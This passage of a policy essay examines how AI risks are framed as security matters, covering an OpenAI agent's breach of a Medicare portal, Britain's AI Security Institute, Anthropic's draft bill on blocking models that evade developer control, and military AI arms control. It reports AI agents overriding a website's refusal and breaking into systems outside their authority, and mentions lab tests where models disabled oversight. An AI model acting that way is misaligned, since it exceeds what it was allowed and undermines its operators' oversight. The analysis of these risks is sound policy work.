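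This was a large response to a small amount of damage, as Albanese acknowledged. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes him calling the direct implications "minor" but the issue serious, because a similar breach elsewhere could do more harm. The PM&C review likewise found the breach significant mainly for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. Ministers were already working on AI standards, and Albanese called the breach "a clear illustration" of why they were needed, so it did not push the government in an entirely new direction.

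### What one breach can prove

One case in June 2026 was enough to refute the claim that AI agents break into computers only when someone tells them to hack. The PM&C review wrote that such incidents "were warnings months ago and are a reality now," and forecast that more would follow. That forecast was well founded, as OpenAI and Anthropic soon disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia.

One case is much weaker evidence of how often such incidents happen. OpenAI found the breach among billions of runs, which suggests that serious incidents are very rare per run. But if one run in two billion led to a breach, 20 billion runs a year would lead to about ten, without any change in how the agents behaved. The true rate could also be higher, because a company finds only the incidents it looks for. This agent lacked the usual safeguards, so its behavior is an unreliable guide to how public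 models behave.

The breach is even weaker evidence about a full loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues' three conditions help show. The agent had some of the skills, though breaking into a poorly defended website is far easier than defeating the oversight of a company that is trying to keep control. It had access to the internet, but not to anything like an energy grid. As for the tendency, it overrode a website's refusal but, according to the published account, did not resist OpenAI. Its operators lost track of what it was doing for almost two months, but nothing suggests they would have had trouble stopping it.

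People who already expected a catastrophe tended to find such events more significant. After the Hugging Face attack, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Ortutay and colleagues that it was "a warning shot to not make them smarter." Whether that inference is reasonable depends on how likely the attack would have been if Soares were wrong.

A calculation makes this clearer. Suppose that before the Medicare breach someone put the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe at 10 percent. Suppose they also thought that a breach of this kind was 90 percent likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 60 percent likely in a safe one, because companies run careless tests in both. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a new estimate of

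(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14

or 14 percent, a small change. But if they had thought such a breach only 5 percent likely in a safe world, the same formula gives 67 percent.

Two people can agree on every fact about the breach and draw different conclusions. Someone who accepts Netragard's explanation will assign a high probability to such a breach even in the safe world, because weak websites and poor harnesses are common. If they had believed that well-trained agents respect a refusal, they should assign a low probability and be alarmed. The figure is meaningful only if people choose it before the event, because afterward they can easily pick one that lets them keep their old opinion.

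A careless test and an insecure website would be a much weaker explanation if an agent had, for example, deleted the logs of its actions or copied itself elsewhere when staff tried to shut it down. OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach includes no behavior like this.

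## Which institutions and remedies a security framing favors

OpenAI's email described the Medicare breach as a website vulnerability, so Services Australia gave it to the staff who fix websites. Labels can affect whole government programs in the same way. When officials call a danger from AI a security matter, they influence which department handles it, which harms that department can ignore, what it keeps secret, and which remedies seem reasonable.

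### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The institute's founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It planned to test advanced models for abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, for effects on society, for weak safeguards, and for signs that people might lose control of them.

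On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would work on. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." The examples did not include loss of control, but Kyle said the institute's work "won't change."

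He was right in the case of loss of control. The institute went on studying the abilities AI systems would need to evade human control, and it runs the Alignment Project. It kept its most speculative subject, which the new name might have led people to expect it to drop, and set aside bias, a present harm.

A security framing therefore favors harms that have an attacker or are large enough to endanger a state, whether they are near or distant. Biased hiring software is already in use, but it has no attacker and its victims are scattered. Other British bodies still enforce the laws on discrimination and data protection, but they would need similar engineers and access to test models as the institute does.

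The renaming also came with a narrower description of whom the institute protects. The original mission mentioned humanity, while Kyle spoke of protecting the citizens of Britain and its allies. This difference doesn't change the result of a test of whether a model resists being shut down, but it could affect whether the institute shares a worrying result with scientists in China.

"Safety" and "security" have no settled meanings in British policy. In *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, Muller (2025) distinguishes people who prioritize AI safety, meaning protection against misuse, from those who prioritize AI security, meaning the defense of systems against novel threats. By those definitions, much of the AI Security Institute's work on criminal use of AI is safety work. Muller is more concerned about who supplies the definitions, and warns that British officials' reliance on technology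 companies may narrow the debate.

### Safety and national security in 883 documents

American policy documents are similarly hard to sort. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores AI policies on five goals, including "safety & security" and "national security," and tested it on 883 documents from Congress, federal agencies, and state and local governments.

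The study compared three classifiers, each of which picked a main goal for every document. One was the researchers' own program, which measures how close a text is in meaning to written definitions of the five goals. The others were two commercial language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. All three assigned broadly similar numbers of documents to antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. They differed mainly in which documents they assigned to safety and which to national security.

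Cybersecurity causes much of the disagreement because it belongs to both categories. Under the team's definitions, it counts as national security when it concerns hostile states or critical infrastructure, and as safety when it concerns testing, incident reports and audits. A bill that required power companies to secure their AI systems, without naming an attacker, would fit both. The 20 policies the team chose as models of safety policy scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7 out of 100) than for safety (53.3).

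The test's design partly explains these results. The team included cybersecurity in both definitions, so classifiers that have to pick one main goal can easily disagree when the two are nearly tied. The team's program also can't tell whether a passage promotes something, restricts it or exempts it. The study therefore doesn't show that lawmakers are confused, but it does suggest that a bill's text often leaves open what kind of agency should carry it out, which gives more influence to whoever chooses the agency.

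A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy, which is responsible for America's nuclear weapons, evaluate advanced AI. Hawley told the news site Raw Story that the country needed to track "the national security risks" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that concern about AI has also drawn in the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The Energy Department has supercomputers and staff who may handle weapons secrets, so it is a sensible place to test whether a model can help someone design a bomb, but not whether it treats job applicants fairly.

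A security agency is also likely to publish less. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contrasts commercial AI, which regulators and the public watch from outside, with AI that states build for defense and intelligence, whose managers work in secret and answer to their superiors. The contrast is conceptual and has no data behind it, and many real agencies fall somewhere in between. But a survey respondent who claimed expertise in national security raised a similar concern, urging Carvão and colleagues to drop the national security category from the tool they were building, partly because the field's "we can't tell you how" habits conflict with transparency.

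Agencies often have good reason for secrecy. If testers published which questions about making a pathogen a model had answered correctly, they would help anyone trying to make one. But secrecy can hide a badly designed test. An agency could reduce that problem by publishing its methods and overall results and letting outside experts with security clearances check the rest.

### When national measures protect other countries

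A government that tries to protect its own nation may protect or endanger everyone else. In their 2009 work on macrosecuritization, Buzan and Wæver distinguished positive and negative links between national and global security. The link is positive when states agree on what the threat is and what needs protection, and negative when they regard each other as the threat. According to Sears, negative links prevailed in past failures.

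Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are somewhat more hopeful. They argue that which threats a government fears, and how it responds to them, matters more than whether it claims to be protecting the nation or humanity.

Safeguards against biological misuse are their main example of a positive link. If the American government, fearing an attack at home, requires AI developers to block help with making pathogens and requires companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, a terrorist planning to attack France faces the same obstacles. Preventing the creation of a pathogen also protects other countries to which it could have spread.

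A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will do too little about threats it shares with other countries. Suppose a safeguard would avert expected losses of $2 billion at home and $6 billion abroad. If it costs $1 billion, the government will adopt it and other countries will benefit for free. If it costs $3 billion, the government will refuse, although the world would gain a net $5 billion. Other countries could solve this by sharing the cost, but only after they agree on the threat.

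Biological weapons also provide a precedent for moving from national to global measures. The United States gave up its weapons program in 1969, partly to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, and this helped make the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention possible. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that states could deal with AI in the same order, first doing what they can alone and then negotiating about the rest. But neither American restraint nor the treaty stopped the Soviet Union from secretly expanding its own program after it signed the convention.

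### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. Such measures would be hard to justify for an ordinary industry, but they seem more reasonable if losing the race would endanger the country.

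AGI did not yet exist, so the commission was acting on speculation about the future, as people who fear losing control of AI do. Both groups expect AGI to be extremely powerful, but those who mainly fear China reaching it first want to speed up development, while those who mainly fear the technology itself usually want to slow it down.

Two countries can both lose by racing. Suppose a crash program is worth 10 to the country that runs it and leaves the other 15 worse off, because the other becomes less secure and because a hurried program is more likely to cause an accident that harms both. If neither country runs a program, each ends up at zero. Each gains 10 by running its own, whatever the other does, but if both do so, each ends up at 10 − 15 = −5.

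In this example, American officials would have good reason to race. If China were certain to run a program, the United States would end up at −5 by racing and at −15 by holding back. Both countries would be better off with an agreement, but each would need some way to check that the other was keeping it. Without one, the danger could grow. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that a country might attack the data centers of a rival close to transformative AI to stop it from pulling ahead.

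A government program could also be more careful than the companies it replaced. It could end the race among American companies, guard model weights better and pause if a test went badly. Those advantages would depend on whether its managers were free to stop, and stopping would be hard in a program that Congress had created to win a race.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to rely less on emergency measures and gradually bring AI into ordinary lawmaking. They think risk-based framing can do harm too, since constant talk of managing risks can make insecurity seem permanent. An ordinary law also has to specify when the government may step in, and how it defines those conditions can determine whether long-term dangers count at all.

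### The imminence test in Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington would decide whether to stop the model.

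The required damage is not especially high. Fifty-one deaths, or a loss of just over $1 billion, would score only 3 out of 5 on Britain's impact scale. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle for long-term risks, as this comparison of five dangers suggests:

| Danger | Cause named in the draft? | Imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| A model that criminals are using to shut down hospitals | Yes | Yes |
| A model that can help someone make a pathogen | Yes | Depends on how a court reads the word |
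| A model that may later escape its developer's control | Yes | Hard to show before it tries |
| AI that speeds up the development of more dangerous AI | No | Probably not |
| A gradual concentration of power in a few companies | No | No |

The draft allows for speculative risks and names one, loss of control, which has never fully happened. But a judge would need evidence that a particular model was about to cause serious harm. A laboratory test in which the model disabled its oversight might not be enough, because the model could behave differently elsewhere. The Medicare breach would have fallen short because it did far too little damage.

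In the pathogen case, the outcome could depend on whether the danger or the harm must be imminent. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), which concerned a similar phrase in American pollution law, the Supreme Court accepted that a threat can be imminent if it exists now, even if its effects come later. On that reading, the government could block a model that could already help make a pathogen, even if a terrorist would still need months to make one. If the attack had to be imminent, the government might have to wait until someone was preparing one. By then, people might have downloaded the model's weights, and no court could recall them.

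The standard of proof also matters. If a judge required the harm to be more likely than not, the government could block a model with a 60 percent chance of injuring 60 people (36 expected injuries) but not one with a 5 percent chance of killing a million (50,000 expected deaths). A test based on expected harm would avoid this result, but the government would have to defend a 5 percent estimate that might rest mostly on argument.

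There are good reasons to require strong evidence. Officials who could block a model because of any conceivable catastrophe could stop almost any release, and they might use that power against a company that had annoyed the president. A judge would make them show their evidence to someone outside the government. But a law could protect companies from such abuse without requiring the danger to be imminent. For instance, it could let the government delay a release for 60 days on weaker evidence and require court approval for a longer delay.

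Critics of Anthropic's draft bill objected to more than the word "imminent." Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the Obernolte-Trahan bill, and argued that it might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision that would override some state laws and called the provision's wording "not precise enough."

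The company said the draft expressed the policy framework it had published in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework covered four catastrophic risks, including AI that speeds up AI development. That risk is not among the draft's three causes. It is the most distant of the four from any direct harm, but a government might need to act on it early, before the resulting systems exist.

An earlier dispute, over a bipartisan Senate bill, also concerned the power to stop a model. Newsquawk, citing the news outlet Punchbowl, reported that Anthropic had pushed for companies to disclose risks publicly but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. An injunction would let the government act on the distant dangers that disclosure would help the public learn about.

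### The case for speed and the case against it

Many opponents of stronger regulatory powers think any rule that slows American developers will help China. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation," not to burden developers with European-style rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice," in which a country gives up safety rules now to win the race and plans to fix any problems later. Abiri argues that it makes sense only if a temporary gain in speed creates a lasting lead, rules slow developers substantially, and getting ahead adds more security than careless deployment removes.

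Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead comes mostly from how quickly China has caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity at the time. However, a small gap in users' votes can hide a larger one on difficult tasks, and the best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. A short lead may also become more valuable. If AI doubles the pace of progress, a six-month lead will be worth as much as a one-year lead was before.

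Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow developers is mixed. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that good rules can be faster than bad ones, but not that they are faster than having none. Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months, which is good evidence against the claim that Chinese companies race without rules. But if leads last only months, as Abiri argues, a six-month delay is a serious setback.

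To test whether racing makes a country safer, Abiri borrows three time horizons from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who presented them to the Senate in 2023:

- Within about a year, the main dangers are AI-made disinformation and cyber-attacks. Abiri concentrates on disinformation and favors labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms promote content, and liability for companies that ignore foreseeable harm.
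- Within one to three years, AI could help more people make biological weapons. Governments would need to test models and screen DNA orders.
- After more than three years, AGI might escape human control. Governments would need rules that apply before deployment, because nobody might be able to recall the system afterward.

Abiri concludes that deregulation removes the tools needed against both near-term and long-term threats. If that is right, people who worry about present threats and people who worry about speculative ones share a reason to oppose it. They would still need different rules, since a label on a fake video offers no protection against an escaped AI. The case for regulating near-term threats is also weaker when those threats come from foreign governments. A Russian intelligence unit running its own model can ignore American labeling rules, although American platforms could still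 look for its fakes.

There are three long-term arguments for speed, and Abiri answers some better than others. The first is that democracies must build AGI before authoritarian states do, so that it reflects democratic values. Abiri replies that a rival could steal or copy the system and remove its safeguards. This reply is persuasive as long as model weights are poorly protected, but a supporter of speed could answer that democracies should both race and guard the weights.

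The second argument is that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, so rules that delay those models would delay the research. Abiri points out that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and still can't reliably fix them. But fixing them might be even harder without access. Abiri's better reply is that rules can let researchers study a model in stages before the public gets it. Biologists did something similar after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where they agreed to continue research on altered DNA under strict containment.

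The third argument is that a country that slows down gives up its lead and gains little safety, because the leader's advantages grow as AI improves itself, while its safety discoveries spread to everyone. Abiri answers that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop defensive research, and that early rules can attract talent and investment. Neither point addresses self-improvement, which chemical weapons are not capable of. If AI did speed up its own research, a small lead might become decisive after all, but there would also be less time to notice and correct a dangerous mistake.

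Abiri argues that precautionary rules would do little harm even if AGI never arrived, but that depends on the rules. The Dodd-Frank banking law, Abiri's own example of badly designed regulation, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. If AGI never arrived, testing models before release would still be useful against hackers and terrorists, but a permanent cap on the size of AI models would be much harder to justify.

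## Military adoption and arms control

Armed forces have to decide how fast to adopt AI before anyone knows how powerful it will become. People who agree about its future can still disagree about policy. For example, a general and a diplomat may both expect machines to settle future battles in seconds, but the general may want them before the enemy has them, while the diplomat may want a treaty that keeps them out of every army.

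### How one scenario supports both speed and restraint

*Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about nuclear weapons and military AI, reports that speakers portray both technologies either as superweapons that could cause a catastrophe or as indispensable to a state's survival. One person can easily hold both views, since no government wants its enemy to be the only one with a weapon that could destroy a country.

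Suppose two rival countries are each considering an autonomous weapon that might malfunction. Neither wants to attack the other, so neither gains by arming alone. If both hold back, neither loses anything. If only one adopts the weapon, it loses 10 through accidents, and the other loses 60 because it is exposed. If both adopt it, each loses 20, because their weapons may also set each other off.

If the rival holds back with probability r, the expected loss is 60(1 − r) from also holding back and 10r + 20(1 − r) from adopting the weapon. Holding back has the lower expected loss when r is above 0.8.

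A speaker who convinces the government that exposure would mean a loss of 120 raises that threshold to 0.91, which favors adoption. A speaker who convinces it that losses from accidents would be twice as large lowers the threshold to 0.5, which favors restraint. If both succeed, every loss doubles and the threshold returns to 0.8, so making all the dangers seem proportionally worse doesn't change the decision. Inspections could change it by giving the government more confidence that its rival was holding back.

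Policymakers seem to treat second place in AI as total defeat. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) contrasts this with earlier arms races. Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, yet its fleet remained a threat during the First World War. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Policymakers could turn out to be right if one country's AI pulled permanently ahead, but China was some months behind in late 2026 and was not defenseless.

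### Systems in use and systems imagined

Armies already use AI to find targets. According to AI Frontiers, American and Israeli forces used it in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and assign strikes, while Iran used it to help target tankers and helicopters. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war.

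At about one target every four minutes, day and night, a single team checking them all would have had four minutes for each, while 15 teams would have had an hour. Strikes could be described as human-approved under either arrangement, but how much control people have depends partly on staffing.

AI could also influence whether a war begins. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to a set of articles on this subject, describes two ways this might happen. In automated self-defense, machines respond without waiting for a person, so a clash between two countries' underwater drones could escalate before either government had decided anything. In decision support, software predicts what an enemy will do or recommends a response, and a leader decides. The leader may defer to the software because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust what computers produce.

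Erskine and Miller say their subject is existing technology, not a future AI that escapes control. But no known war has begun in either of the ways they describe, so the harm is still speculative. Their article appeared in January 2026, before OpenAI's agents acted outside their authority and broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Military software might also act outside its authority.

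The best-known imagined danger is a machine that launches nuclear weapons. An essay in AI Frontiers describes a King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time in simulated crises, but argues that no leader would hand such a decision to a machine. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and American law calls for keeping a human involved. A review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions, although a military might not advertise such projects.

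In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the final step, but the leaders had delegated much of the decision in advance because they feared losing the chance to retaliate. A government with only minutes of warning might feel the same fear.

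According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, but maneuvering hypersonic missiles could cut that to less than ten. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's main effect is through the advice it gives people about escalation and bargaining. AI Frontiers expects leaders to trust their own judgment over a machine's, while Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will defer to the machine. Shorter warnings give leaders less chance to question the advice, so it matters less who formally decides.

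Maas, Matteucci and Cooke consider how military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. They focus on swarms of autonomous weapons and on AI's connections with nuclear forces, where they identify six ways it could raise the risk. The nuclear route requires less from AI, because the warheads already exist and one bad recommendation might be enough. A swarm would have to be enormous to do comparable damage.

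### Why apocalyptic pictures may favor managing weapons over banning them

*Apocalyptic imaginaries* identifies two shared pictures of the future, "exceptionalism" and "control," in the debates about both nuclear weapons and military AI. It reports that together they lead governments to emphasize risk management and non-proliferation, meaning efforts to stop a weapon from spreading, over disarmament and preventive bans. Securitization theory suggests nearly the opposite, that people who describe a technology as a threat to survival will ask for exceptional measures, such as a ban.

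Giving up a weapon can look reckless if the weapon could decide whether a state survives, and unnecessary if people also believe that careful procedures can control it. Governments then focus on keeping others from getting the weapon and on preventing accidents. For example, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament, while the other members promised not to acquire any. Export controls on AI chips and rules about human oversight follow the same pattern.

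It is hard to show that the way people picture a weapon causes the policy on it. A government that has already decided to keep a weapon will find it convenient to call it both exceptional and controllable. Biological weapons are also a counterexample, because states banned them even though people associated them with uncontrollable plagues.

Managing a weapon is sometimes at least as effective as trying to ban it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, while hotlines and safer warheads have probably made accidental war less likely. Critics who want a ban on military AI have to show that the countries with the most advanced weapons would join it, or that it would restrain them even if they didn't.

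### The campaign against "killer robots"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, launched publicly in 2013 to demand a preventive ban on fully autonomous weapons. A decade later it had almost 200 member organizations and the support of thousands of experts and more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, but it had not secured a treaty. Campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each won a ban in much less than ten years.

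Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, argue that the successes of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots worked against it, a problem they call "over-securitization." The Campaign broadened its base to include activists, scientists, governments and parts of the United Nations (*hybridization*), and it deepened the sense of insecurity about the weapons (*grafting*). Both required a message that anyone could understand, and the public already associated such weapons with *The Terminator*. The simplified picture drew support but no longer matched the weapons that armies were developing, so opponents could easily dismiss it.

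Autonomous weapons are harder to define than landmines. Solovyeva and Hynek sort weapons by how much of an attack they carry out alone and by whether they follow a script or adapt to what they sense. A landmine kills without an operator, but its "script" is only a pressure switch. Israel's Harpy drone can circle for hours and then attack a radar it has detected, but people set its search area in advance and it is not meant for use against humans. A Predator drone can fly itself, but a person decides when to fire. Solovyeva and Hynek reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for a system that selects a human target, decides to attack and carries out the attack without human involvement.

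Whether autonomous weapons are a present threat therefore depends on the definition. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), UN guidance covers any weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Harpy would probably qualify, which would mean such weapons have existed for decades. Under Solovyeva and Hynek's definition, Harpy and most other systems in service in 2023 did not qualify, so the Campaign was warning mainly about future weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticizes existing frameworks for not separating weapons that use modern AI from older automatic ones, and proposes a definition based on how a weapon behaves.

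Solovyeva and Hynek do not oppose a ban, but they recommend a more expert debate aimed at the minimum that every state can accept. One weakness in their comparison with earlier campaigns is that those campaigns did not need agreement from states that depended on the weapons. The countries that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions left the UN's consensus-based forum and wrote their own treaties, which the United States, Russia and China did not join. States did agree to ban blinding lasers in that forum, but no major army depended on them. The Campaign has so far needed agreement from states that want the weapon it opposes, so it might have failed even with calmer rhetoric.

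### Race language and safety thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race and of existential risk is lowering the standard armies use to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use. Both are from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry.

Their model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the field of technological risk analysis. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 1 death a year for every 10,000 people and a design target of 1 for every 100 million. A *risk threshold* is a level above which somebody must act. Starr thought engineers should calculate risks and society should decide which to accept. He also distinguished harm to individuals from total harm. If only the total matters, disabling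 one person for a year is no worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr associated this way of counting with autocratic governments and armies.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over the decision as well as the calculation. They call this "safety revisionism" because its promoters keep engineering terms such as "safety case" but change their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A general-purpose AI model has no particular use, so a company can publish a "safety case" for it without showing that it is safe for choosing targets.

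A distant scenario can be used to justify exceeding any practical limit on civilian deaths. Suppose the limit for an AI targeting aid is 2 mistaken civilian deaths a year, and the aid would cause 200. Its supporters argue that deploying it early cuts the chance of losing a great war by 0.1 percentage points, and that such a defeat would kill 10 million people. By that estimate, early deployment averts 10,000 expected deaths, so the aid would seem worthwhile even if it killed 9,000 civilians. Nobody can check the estimated reduction in the chance of defeat, although investigators could count the civilians killed by mistake.

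Khlaaf and Myers West add that weaker standards could leave the United States less secure, since enemies can exploit unreliable systems. This is their strongest point, because even someone who cares only about winning the race has to accept it.

They are less convincing when they treat race language and existential-risk language as one cause. Someone who fears AI will escape control usually wants stricter tests, and the AI Futures Project wants a pause. In the two-rival model, fear of the enemy favors adoption, while fear of accidents favors restraint. People weaken the threshold when they apply the word "existential" to defeat by China.

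Fear of a rival was already overriding safety in Starr's time. American bombers carried nuclear weapons in flight during the 1960s because commanders feared a surprise attack, and crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material. A government can legitimately count military advantage as a benefit when it sets a threshold for acceptable risk, but those who claim the advantage should have to give evidence for it, as engineers do for the risk.

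### Whether fear has produced arms control

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, defend the use of frightening scenarios. They draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people can agree more easily on the evils they must avoid than on the goods they want, and that imagining the worst shows them what they need to protect. Kritski and Almeida argue that fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control, and that pressure from governments, scientists and health organizations led to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. They hope that concern about autonomous weapons will do the same. The scenarios they have in mind involve people using AI to cause extreme harm, not machines deciding to exterminate humanity.

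The Biological Weapons Convention supports, in one respect, those who want to restrict military AI before its worst risks materialize. States banned the entire class of biological weapons before anyone had caused the worldwide epidemic that people feared, although Japan had spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War.

Fear was only one cause of the ban on biological weapons. The United States lost little by giving up its biological program in 1969, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them, and because it already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union hide its program.

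Chemical weapons killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, so their harm was not speculative. Yet armies thought them useful, and states did not agree on a full ban until 1993, after Iraq had used them in the 1980s and the Cold War had ended. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, although the evidence of harm was much weaker, because armies found them less useful. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, unlike the biological one. AI targeting resembles chemical weapons in its usefulness to armies, which already use it and want more.

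The nuclear record is mixed too. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fallout from earlier tests was by then a present harm, which also helped bring about the ban. But the American stockpile kept growing until 1967, when it reached about 31,000 warheads. Kritski and Almeida's argument must also account for the failure of the Baruch Plan in the 1940s, when fear of the bomb was fresh. Fear seems to help most when governments can reduce a danger without giving up something they value.

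### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On November 21, 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, decided to start developing international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

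A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the parties settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

The step forward was small. In 2023 the parties had asked the same group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature," according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts may now write the instrument itself, but its nature is still undecided. A Peruvian ambassador had proposed negotiating a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention.

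Three weeks earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 countries had voted to move to negotiations and five had voted against. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. In Geneva, every decision needed consensus among the convention's parties, so the United States or Russia could block a treaty alone. The parties last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

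These figures count against over-securitization as the main explanation. If science-fiction imagery had discredited the Campaign, it should have struggled to persuade governments, but most supported its aim. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Neither position depends on dismissing killer robots as science fiction. In Solovyeva and Hynek's favor, the result is close to what they recommended, an expert process with a modest common aim.

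The decision only partly fits the claim in *Apocalyptic imaginaries*. The parties put off a binding ban, but Thöni expects the experts to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states should only regulate. Some weapons could therefore still be prohibited.

The Geneva talks deal mainly with the present and near future. The Campaign's director told AFP that AI was already part of targeting on the battlefield. But the definition in the UN guidance leaves out decision-support software if a person approves each strike, however quickly. Much of the AI that armies used against Iran may therefore fall outside the rules. The talks also do not cover nuclear command or the decision to go to war. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes a broader view. Its president told the UN Security Council three days later that no technology or method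 of war should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

### The Shenzhen summit

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Geneva conference. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control," as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

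Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." SI, short for "super intelligence," is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

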